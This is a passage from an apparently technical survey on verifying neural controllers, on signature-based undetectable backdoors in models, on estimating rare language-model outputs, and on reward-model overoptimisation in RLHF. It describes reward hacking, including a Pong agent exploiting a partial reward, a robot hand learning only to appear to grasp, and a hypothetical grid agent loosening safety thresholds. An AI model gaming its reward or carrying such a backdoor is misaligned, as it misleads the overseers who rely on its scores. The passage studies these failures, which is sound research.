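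The choice of examples affects how quickly the loop finishes. *Formal Synthesis of Lyapunov Neural Networks* (2020) warns that a network given one or two violations at a time may overfit to them, and the solver then finds a long series of others nearby. The paper proposes giving the network additional points with each violation.

For the pendulum, Chang and colleagues proved that the conditions hold for all states with √(θ² + ω²) up to 6, except in a tiny ball around the target where rounding errors would interfere. The resulting region of attraction was about three times the size of the standard controller's. The table gives times relative to the pendulum's.

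| System | State variables | Learning time | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Hovering ducted fan | 6 | 57 | 85 |
| Two-link balancing robot | 4 | 235 | 764 |

The robot took longer than the fan despite having fewer state variables, so the number of variables is only a rough guide to difficulty. Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly for the fan and the robot to avoid numerical problems in the solver, so those two proofs establish slightly less than the pendulum's.

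### Bound propagation and branch-and-bound

Later verifiers mostly compute bounds on a network's output over a whole region, then divide the region wherever the bounds are too loose. A network with two neurons is enough to show the method. Each applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

Suppose a cart is x metres to the right of its target and drifts away at x metres per second. The controller drives it back at a speed of

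p(x) = 2.2 + 2 ReLU(x − 2) − 2 ReLU(x − 4).

The score V = x² falls whenever F(x) = p(x) − x is positive. The task is to prove that F(x) is positive for every x from 1 to 5.

The crudest method takes the worst value of each part separately. The first neuron's output is at least 0, the second's is at most 1, and x is at most 5, so F is at least 2.2 + 0 − 2 − 5 = −4.8. This bound is too low to be useful because it combines values that cannot occur together. When x is 5, the first neuron's output is 3, not 0.

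Bound propagation keeps track of x by replacing each neuron with a straight line. If a neuron's input z ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

The first neuron adds to F, so the proof needs a line below it, and α = 0.75 works best here. The second subtracts from F, so the proof needs the line above it, which is (x − 1)/4. Substituting both gives

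F(x) ≥ 2.2 − x + 1.5(x − 2) − 0.5(x − 1) = −0.3.

This is much closer, but still not positive. Branch-and-bound now splits the range at x = 3 and repeats the calculation on each half.

| Range of x | First neuron | Second neuron | Proven minimum of F | True minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | replaced by a line | replaced by a line | −0.3 | 0.2 |
| 1 to 3 | replaced by a line | always 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
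| 3 to 5 | always x − 2 | replaced by a line | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Both halves have positive minimums, so the proof is complete. Splitting helped because it left only one neuron to approximate in each half. If the constant in p(x) were 1.9 instead of 2.2, F would be negative for x between 1.9 and 2.1. Ten random tests would all miss that interval 60% of the time, but the verifier could not prove a positive minimum for any range that included part of it.

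*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading verifier that does this for tens of thousands of subregions at once on a graphics processor. It first looks for a violation by following the gradient from many starting points, because finding one makes a proof unnecessary. If it finds none, it calculates bounds for the whole region and then starts splitting it. It can run out of time and return "unknown", which is not evidence that the network is safe.

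### Results in 2026

In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained and verified networks for a pendulum and a path-following vehicle, each with two state variables. The Lyapunov networks had 321 to 342 adjustable parameters and the controllers had 177, far fewer in total than the 3,980 weights in Pollack and Blair's backgammon network. Some designs guaranteed a positive score by construction, which left only the third condition to prove.

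| | Pendulum | Path following |
|---|---|---|
| Average total time, five network designs | 239 to 359 seconds | 107 to 156 seconds |
| Average total time, quadratic score | 159 seconds | 73 seconds |
| Runs verified within 15 minutes, network designs | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Average area proven safe, best network design | 821 | 24 |
| Average area proven safe, quadratic score | 324 | 56 |

The times include training on a desktop computer. For the vehicle, a quadratic score like the one in the small-angle example gave a larger proven region than any network, so a more flexible function does not always do better. Running times were also hard to predict. In a separate test on the vehicle, relaxing a limit on the network's steepness increased the total time from about two and a half minutes to 16. As in the earlier work, the proofs leave out a small area around the target, so they can show that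 the system gets close to the target and stays there, but not that it converges to it exactly.

The verification competition VNN-COMP includes a harder problem, a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane. Its position, tilt and their rates of change make six state variables. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) reports that, in the simpler version, the organisers allowed 100 seconds for each proof and sized the regions to fit that limit. Each region was half as wide as the full one in every dimension, so it had 1/64 of the volume. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes a version in which a small network trained to imitate the quadrotor replaces its equations. A proof then applies to that network, and someone still has to establish how closely the network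 matches the aircraft. Even with exact equations, a proof does not cover effects the equations leave out, such as a worn motor or a gust of wind.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) splits the region along the lines where neurons switch on or off. The network has a constant slope within each piece, so the score is positive throughout the piece if it is positive at the corners, and the method only has to bound the system's equations. In the paper's example, a candidate with eight neurons divided a two-variable region into 16 pieces, ten of which contained violations. Yarbrough and colleagues report listing the pieces over 150 times faster than competing tools, which let them prove the stability of systems that other verifiers had failed on.

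### Why these proofs do not reach Go or text

Dividing each state variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for a pendulum and a million for a quadrotor. Verifiers avoid much of this work by splitting only where they need to, but that saving is not guaranteed. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU network against the Lyapunov conditions is co-NP-complete, so no method can settle every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, still call scalability "the central obstacle" and say the best solvers cannot yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomous machines. The problem would be larger still for Go, where the board has 361 points and KataGo's network is vastly larger than any of those above.

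A verifier also needs a formula to prove. The Lyapunov conditions provide one that refers only to a state and how it changes. In Go, correct scores have to agree from one move to the next, but a network that only approximates them will break that rule in most positions, even if it plays well. Researchers could instead try to prove a narrower claim, such as that the value head never rates a ring of stones as safe when the opponent can force its capture. They would first have to know that the network might misjudge rings, and they would need a way to determine which captures can be forced. Endgame tables determine forced outcomes only for chess and checkers positions with few pieces.

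For text, nobody has a formula for which of two answers is better, but a verifier could in principle prove that replacing a word with a synonym never changes a reward model's score by more than some amount. As with the consistency tests in chess, a model could pass and still give incorrect scores.

### A planted flaw that queries cannot find

When a proof is impractical, a tester can still query the model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, showed that querying can fail completely if whoever trained the model is dishonest. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a network for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets it change the decision on any application by slightly altering the input.

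The general construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone with the matching public key can check. The company modifies the network to reverse its decision when the least important digits of an application contain a valid signature. Otherwise, the network behaves exactly like the original. The company can then sell applicants the digits they need. To find an input on which the two networks differ, a bank would, in effect, have to forge a signature.

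The result depends on the assumptions that nobody can forge signatures efficiently and that the tester has a realistic amount of computing time. Under these assumptions, no choice of queries will help the tester, even if a trained adversary chooses them. Even a tester who has seen examples of altered applications cannot make a new one. The 3/n rule still holds because altered inputs almost never appear in ordinary data, but the low failure rate offers no protection against someone with the key.

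With this construction, a tester who reads the network's weights could notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues have a stronger result that covers such a tester, but only for two simple kinds of network built on random features. The dishonest trainer follows the standard procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Detecting this would require solving problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A fast verifier that accepted the honest networks and always rejected the backdoored ones would detect the tampering, so under these assumptions no such verifier can exist for these networks.

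These results concern deliberately hidden flaws and do not imply that accidental errors are equally hard to find. Wang and colleagues found KataGo's errors by training an opponent against it. Some defences work without detecting the flaw. The bank could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the company ran the agreed training procedure, though this is expensive and does not work if the bank is also paying for the company's expertise. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor if the bank knows the size of the alterations that trigger it. Further training by the bank may not help, because the signature backdoor can survive it.

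### Estimating failures too rare to sample

A developer may want to know how likely an accidental failure is without ever having seen one. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate this on small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated how often a model would output a particular token next when given random inputs. They selected tokens with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they measured using about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would almost always have returned an estimate of zero.

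One approach was importance sampling, which uses the same weights as off-policy evaluation. Suppose an output occurs for one input in a million, and all the inputs that cause it contain a certain rare word. A tester who makes that word 10,000 times more common will see the output in about one test in 100, and can divide by 10,000 to get the original rate. It is hard to find out which inputs to make more common, so Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to guide the search.

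The other approach needs no example of the output. It records the numbers in the model's last layer, splits each record into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. With 65,536 records, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the fraction of these that would produce the rare token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes the method's overestimates of rare events mainly to this dependence.

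Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling does not work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure, as with a signature backdoor. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a given output is infeasible, yet anyone who recognises the function can estimate that output's probability by treating the outputs as random. Wu and Hilton are therefore still interested in methods that examine a model's internal workings, despite those methods' weaker results so far.

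The tests were much simpler than the failures developers worry about. Each input token was chosen independently, and the output was a single token, which a filter could easily block. Wu and Hilton also corrected each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other, similarly rare tokens. A developer would not have those probabilities for failures too rare to measure.

Newer work deals with more realistic outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates how often a model would give a harmful answer to a given prompt by creating an unsafe version of the model, sampling its answers and reweighting them. It reports estimating probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 samples from the original model would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*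 (2026) applies another method to ten openly available models and to commercial ones. Its estimates agreed closely with direct sampling where both were practical, and the paper claims accuracy only in that range.

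## Reward models learned from human comparisons, and what optimisation does to them

When there is no result to predict and no formula to check an output against, developers can ask people to compare outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a reward model to predict people's choices, then train a policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This works well up to a point, but with further training the reward model's score can keep rising while the outputs get worse.

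### From a choice to a score

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each output has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers output A to output B is

P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose a reward model scores two explanations of why O should not take the corner at noughts and crosses, giving A 1.2 and B 0.2. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's choice. Training raises the chosen explanation's score and lowers the other's, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the rejected explanation. With a learning rate of 0.1, and scores that can change independently, one comparison has the following effect.

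| Person's choice | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New P(A over B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 1.227 | 0.173 | 0.742 |
| B | 1.31 | 1.127 | 0.273 | 0.701 |

An unexpected choice changes the scores more than an expected one. A real reward model computes all its scores with one neural network, so the comparison also changes the scores of explanations that nobody has rated.

Only differences between scores matter, because adding 10 to every score would leave every prediction the same. The formula also puts all outputs in a single ranking. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time, each pair differs by 1 point. A then scores 2 points more than C, and the model has to predict that people prefer A to C 88% of the time. If people preferred C to A, no set of scores could predict all three preferences, just as no ratings could predict the results between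 KataGo, its adversary and human beginners.

### Robots and Atari games trained on comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues applied the formula to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A person watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and chose the better one, called them equal or declined to compare them. The reward model predicted a reward for each moment, and r was the total over a clip. The researchers also assumed that raters choose at random 10% of the time, since they make some mistakes even when one clip is much better.

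The policy trained on the predicted rewards while people compared clips of its behaviour and the reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far. Most raters were contractors who had read one or two sentences about the task. They took three to five seconds per comparison, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

These tasks already had a true reward, which the researchers hid from the program and used only to measure the results. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward in eight robot tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. The program never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. In the driving game Enduro, it did better than a standard method trained on the true reward, because raters rewarded any progress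 towards passing other cars. Each result with human raters came from a single run.

Christiano and colleagues taught Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to do repeated backflips using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour. Nobody had written a reward for backflips, so the researchers could check the result only by watching the robot.

### Why the reward model needed fresh comparisons

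In another experiment, the researchers collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, where each player tries to hit a ball past the other, this sometimes produced a program that had learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

This failure occurred because all the clips came from early policies. Christiano and colleagues explain that the reward model had captured only part of the true reward, and that maximising this part led to bizarre behaviour. Human error was not the cause, because in these runs a program supplied the comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward.

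Suppose one in 20 early clips shows a lost point, but only one in 2,000 shows a won point. At two clips per comparison, 5,500 comparisons would then include about 550 lost points and five or six won points. The reward model would learn that missing the ball is bad but get little evidence that scoring is good. Once the policy could return every ball, the reward model might rate an endless rally as highly as a winning shot.

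Fresh comparisons help because they use clips of the policy's current behaviour. If the policy no longer misses the ball, the clips differ mainly in whether it scores, so the raters' choices teach the reward model about scoring. Adding ring positions to KataGo's training had a similar purpose, and fresh comparisons can go out of date in the same way.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

Developers of language models also limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximise

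average reward-model score − c × D(π‖π₀).

Here π is the current policy, π₀ is usually the policy before this training, and c sets the strength of the limit. D is the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For a single prompt, it is the sum of π ln(π/π₀) over all possible replies. If a model gave two replies a probability of 50% each before training and now gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2 = 0.37 nats.

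A developer can also use best-of-n sampling, which means leaving the policy unchanged, generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The KL divergence of the resulting distribution from the original policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000.

### The gold and proxy experiment

To find out how much optimisation is safe, researchers have to measure true quality at many distances from the original policy. Human ratings are expensive, and the differences in quality can be small. So in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human raters with a large reward model.

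The researchers took a six-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions, and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

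The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. This is overoptimisation. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the fitted gold curves are

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy. The numbers α and β differ between methods and reward models. A larger α means a faster initial gain, and a larger β means an earlier decline.

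Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The curve's slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d = α/(2β) = 2, where the gold score is α²/(4β) = 1. The table assumes that the proxy score is 1.3d.

| Answers generated | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.54 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.16 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.11 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 5.20 | 0 |

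Generating 1,000 answers instead of 147 loses only 5% of the best gain in gold score. With 24 million answers, the chosen answer has the highest proxy score in the table, but its gold score is no better than that of a single answer from the original policy.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on up to 60,000. They report that it predicted these results accurately, which is stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

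With larger proxies, gold scores were higher and declined more slowly. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Repeating comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.693 on test pairs. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times reduced the loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, while training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655.

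Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not increase the gold score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy. The penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on other training settings. Reinforcement learning also reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n before its gold score peaked, so a divergence that is safe for one method is not a reliable limit for the other.

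Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, because independent, normally distributed noise alone would not make the score fall. If longer answers were better in that data, the proxy might learn to score longer answers higher in general. Optimisation could then lengthen answers beyond the point where extra length improved them.

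Their formula also gives an estimate of the benefit of fresh comparisons. If a developer divides the distance d into k equal parts and trains a new reward model before each part, the predicted gold score increases by βd ln k. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, reinforcement learning with one reward model peaks at d = 2.72 with a score of 1.36. Four reward models would raise the score at that distance by 1.88, to 3.24. This calculation assumes that α and β stay the same for every new reward model and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test it, and they expect it to fail if the parts become too short.

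### What ten times more comparisons buys

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit on the gain that depends on both the number of comparisons and the distance the policy may move:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

- σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible answers.
- K is the KL divergence allowed.
- M is the number of comparisons.
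- p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

The proof assumes that quality is normally distributed and independent between answers. The gain from moving K nats is then at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and setting t = √(2K)/σ minimises this bound at σ√(2K). The part with M follows because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other answer, so the policy cannot be expected to do better than the best of those 2pM. As in the examples of the selection effect, the expected best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number.

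When ln M is the smaller quantity, the data limit the gain, and moving the policy further cannot raise the bound. The proof also covers labels with random noise. Aouad and colleagues show that some choices of comparisons and policy come close to the bound.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The gold model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts about coding, mathematics and other topics. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192.

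For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gains of ten reward models. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, which was not a statistically significant difference, while curves in √M and M explained 80% and 57%. For the larger proxies with noiseless labels, √(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation, significantly more than ln M. When Aouad and colleagues added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits for the two smaller proxies fell to 95–96%, and ln M did slightly better for the smallest. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence that extra comparisons bring rapidly diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

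If the gain is proportional to √(ln M), increasing the comparisons from 30,000 to 300,000 raises the gain by about 11% (√(12.61/10.31) = 1.106). The next tenfold increase adds about 9%. Doubling the gain achieved with 30,000 comparisons would take 30,000^4, or about 8 × 10^17, comparisons. The fitted curves also include a constant, so the percentages in the experiment need not match these exactly.

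The theory suggests setting K close to ln(pM), but p is hard to estimate. With M = 30,000 comparisons and p = 1, K would be about 10.3 nats, equivalent to best-of-n with about 80,000 answers. With p = 0.001, K would be about 3.4 nats, equivalent to about 80 answers. A developer can therefore use the theory to judge how the limit should grow with the data, but not to choose a specific value.

The bound also applies only to comparisons chosen without knowledge of the answers' quality. It does not cover a developer who keeps collecting comparisons on the current policy, as Christiano and colleagues did. Aouad and colleagues approximated the ideal result of reinforcement learning by giving more weight to high-scoring answers in a fixed sample, rather than training policies. They also did not use human raters.

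### When a small KL divergence gives no protection

Kwa and colleagues show that KL limits can fail when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution.

Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x², and errors are unrelated to quality. A policy can raise its average score by choosing a few badly overrated answers slightly more often. The last column gives √(2K), the most that normal errors with standard deviation 1 could add to the average score at the same KL divergence K.

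| Error in the favoured answers | Original probability | New probability | KL divergence | Added to average score | Most that normal errors could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | 10^−8 | 1% | 0.128 | at least 100 | 0.51 |
| Over 1 million | 10^−12 | 0.1% | 0.020 | at least 1,000 | 0.20 |
| Over 100 million | 10^−16 | 0.01% | 0.003 | at least 10,000 | 0.07 |

In each row, the policy moves less than in the row above, but its score rises more. The favoured answers are of average quality, so the true gain is zero. A limit on KL divergence would have to be zero to rule out such policies. When errors are normally distributed, a small divergence allows only a small error in the average score.

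The proxy scores in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* show no sign of error tails as heavy as those under the 1/x² rule. If errors had followed that rule, increasing best-of-n from 1,000 to 60,000 answers would have raised the expected error of the top answer almost eightfold. The measured proxy scores instead grew roughly in proportion to d, which increases by only 30% over that range. However, the experiments could easily have missed an error that occurs once in a billion answers, and reinforcement learning might still make such an error common.

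A developer can also cap the reward model's score, which limits how large its errors can be. But all answers that would have scored above the cap then receive the same score, and smaller errors remain.

Heavy-tailed errors alone do not fully explain the gold and proxy experiment. If errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-n cannot make answers worse on average than the original policy's, because among answers with equal errors it still favours the better ones. The fitted curves eventually fall below the original policy's average. If the curves are accurate that far from the original policy, some errors must be related to quality, for example because the reward model gives higher scores to padding that makes answers worse.

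### A fixed objective and a very capable agent

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied an agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score. Its objective depends only on outcomes and stays fixed. In their example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid and scores higher when there are fewer outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acted at random would probably do little harm, because it would lack the skill to change the grid's software.

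They proved that an objective safe for such an agent must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about what the designer wants.

- v is the lowest average value the designer would accept, on a scale from −1 to 1.
- u is the average value from maximising the best objective chosen without information about the designer's wishes, plus half the standard deviation of that value.
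- a is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

Suppose v is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a million. The expression in brackets is then 2.33, so the objective needs at least 2.33 million bits. A choice between two outputs provides at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons in the previous experiment would not be enough on their own. Marklund and colleagues think realistic cases would require far more, perhaps millions or billions of terabytes.

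The proof assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that a blackout is bad on Monday would reveal nothing about whether one is bad on Tuesday. This is a strong assumption about reward models, which developers use because they can generalise. Marklund and colleagues therefore proved a second result, in which outcomes fall into groups and every outcome in a group has the same value. Here, *a* is the chance of reaching some outcome in a group.

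They argue that grouping might not help much, because similar outcomes may be attainable in the same circumstances. If all the outcomes in a group are possible together or impossible together, a stays at one in a million. But if a group contains 1,000 outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, a rises to about one in 1,000 and the requirement falls to about 2,300 bits. The size of the requirement therefore depends on which outcomes people value similarly and how often at least one of them is attainable, and the proof does not determine either.

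The information can come from sources other than comparisons. A reward model for text usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, which contains many statements about what people want. It is not known whether this is enough for a perfect maximiser, because the theorem gives only a minimum and does not identify which objectives would be safe.

A less capable agent may be useful with much less information. Marklund and colleagues proved a result they call Goldilocks' Law: given any positive number of bits of information, optimising some objective up to some limit does better than the best policy chosen without information. This result fits the rise and fall of the gold score, but it doesn't show what the right limit is or guarantee that a given reward model has a useful one.

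This result is compatible with the heavy-tail result because its proof assumes finite numbers of policies and outcomes, so errors are bounded. The safe limit may still be too strict to be useful. Ideal training with a KL penalty multiplies each answer's probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the strength of optimisation, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A bad answer with an original probability of 10^−12 and a score of one million starts to dominate when λ reaches ln(10^12)/10^6, or about 0.000028. If the other scores have a standard deviation of 1, optimisation this weak raises their average by only about 0.00003.

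Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective as the agent acts, a case their theorem does not cover. Such updating is closer to what Christiano and colleagues did with Atari games, but it still requires people to notice a dangerous change before the agent has done serious harm.

### Ensembles and pessimistic scores

Developers can train several reward models and average their scores. They can also score pessimistically, by taking the lowest score or subtracting a penalty when the models disagree. Conservative value estimates for recorded data are a similar precaution.

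Averaging the reward models' scores removes errors that differ between the models but keeps errors they share. Suppose quality and each reward model's error have a variance of 1, as in the earlier example of choosing the best of 100 candidates.

| Reward models | Correlation between their errors | Variance of average error | Expected quality of best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.00 | 1.77 |
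| 5 | 0 | 0.20 | 2.29 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.98 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 0.92 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | 0.90 | 1.82 |

If the errors of different reward models have a correlation of 0.9, using even an unlimited number of models raises the quality of the chosen answer by only 3%. Reward models trained on the same comparisons, or built from the same language model, could easily have highly correlated errors.

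Pessimistic scoring, which takes the lowest score from several reward models, can also fail when the models share an error. Suppose three models score a sound answer 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1, and a poor one 1.0, 4.5 and 5.0. The poor answer has the higher average, but pessimistic scoring correctly selects the sound one. If all three models overrate long answers and give a padded one 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, pessimistic scoring selects the padded answer.

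Experiments suggest that these methods help but do not solve the problem. Aouad and colleagues cite work by Coste, Eisenstein, Huang and their colleagues as evidence that ensembles and pessimistic adjustments can reduce overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of their 2023 paper that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In the Hopper experiments with recorded data, a more extreme example, taking the lowest estimate from 20 networks still left errors in the thousands.

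Disagreement among reward models is also an imperfect guide to where they need more data. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the clips on which the models disagreed most. In some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

### Whether a gold model can stand in for people

Researchers can measure a whole curve cheaply with a gold model, but it is also a reward model and can score unusual answers wrongly. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* includes the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

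| Answers generated | Selected answer, in brief | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The riddle's usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher, so replacing the sponge with the pothole counted as an improvement in the experiment. One riddle cannot show how often this happened, and Gao and colleagues note that results for single questions follow the overall trend less closely than averages do.

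Errors that the gold model shares with the proxies would make overoptimisation look milder than it is, because responses that exploit those errors would score well on both. This was a particular concern in the OpenAI experiment, where the gold model and the proxies all used the GPT-3 design. Aouad and colleagues reduced the problem by using a Llama model as the gold model and Qwen models as proxies, but models from different companies can still learn the same preference from similar text or ratings.

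The noise that Aouad and colleagues added does not fully represent people either. It made close comparisons less reliable, but it did not favour any feature of an answer other than its gold score, such as confidence, which some raters might prefer.

Christiano and colleagues compared human labels with synthetic labels based on the true reward. In the robot tasks, human labels were between half as useful as synthetic ones and equally useful, except with the four-legged Ant robot, where human labels worked better. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse, and often matched the results from 40% fewer synthetic labels. Synthetic labels were a reasonable substitute in many of these tasks, although the Qbert result would have been hard to predict from them. Judging a two-second clip of a robot is also easier than judging a long answer about medicine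 or law.

The gold-model experiments give stronger evidence that quality rises and then falls than they do about where it peaks for human raters. To locate that peak, people would have to compare outputs from policies at several distances from the original. Measuring a preference near 50% with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 independent comparisons, so a curve with 20 points would take about 50,000.

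Even those comparisons would measure only what raters prefer. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A curve based on those raters' choices would have risen as the hand appeared more convincingly to grasp the ball.

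## Direct tests of reward models: benchmarks and complete searches

Developers usually start testing a reward model by having it score a fixed set of answers whose correct ranking they already know, which is cheaper than training a policy and asking people to rate it. Such a benchmark is a sampled test. For single-token replies, researchers have also run a complete test, which scores every possible reply. For longer replies, they have tried an adversarial test, which searches for replies with extreme scores.

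### How a benchmark works

Each item in a benchmark has a prompt, a better answer and at least one worse answer. The reward model scores each answer, and its accuracy is the share of items in which the better answer scores highest. Accuracy ignores the size of the difference, so scores of 0.51 and 0.50 count the same as scores of 5 and −5.

*RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used benchmark, covers chat, reasoning and safety. It has 2,985 prompts with two answers each, according to *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), so guessing picks the better answer about half the time. Many of the pairs came from existing tests of language models. The benchmark became less useful as reward models improved. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports that by late 2024, among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

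### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them came from people's conversations with chatbots and had not appeared in earlier tests. The researchers also checked that the prompts did not overlap with 20 common tests of language models. Except in the "ties" group, each prompt has one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%.

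| Group | Prompts | What the better answer does | How the researchers checked the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | avoids factual errors | two language models had to agree |
| Precise instructions | 160 | obeys an exact rule, such as not using the letter u | a program, then by hand |
| Mathematics | 183 | reaches the correct result | majority vote of models' answers, then by hand |
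| Safety | 450 | refuses or complies as appropriate | a language model with written criteria, then by hand |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question asked | checked the method, not every item |
| Ties | 102 | is one of several correct answers | by hand |

The answers came from 20 language models and, in some cases, from people. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to favour answers from the language model they were built on, so a benchmark with answers from only one model family would give that family's reward models an advantage.

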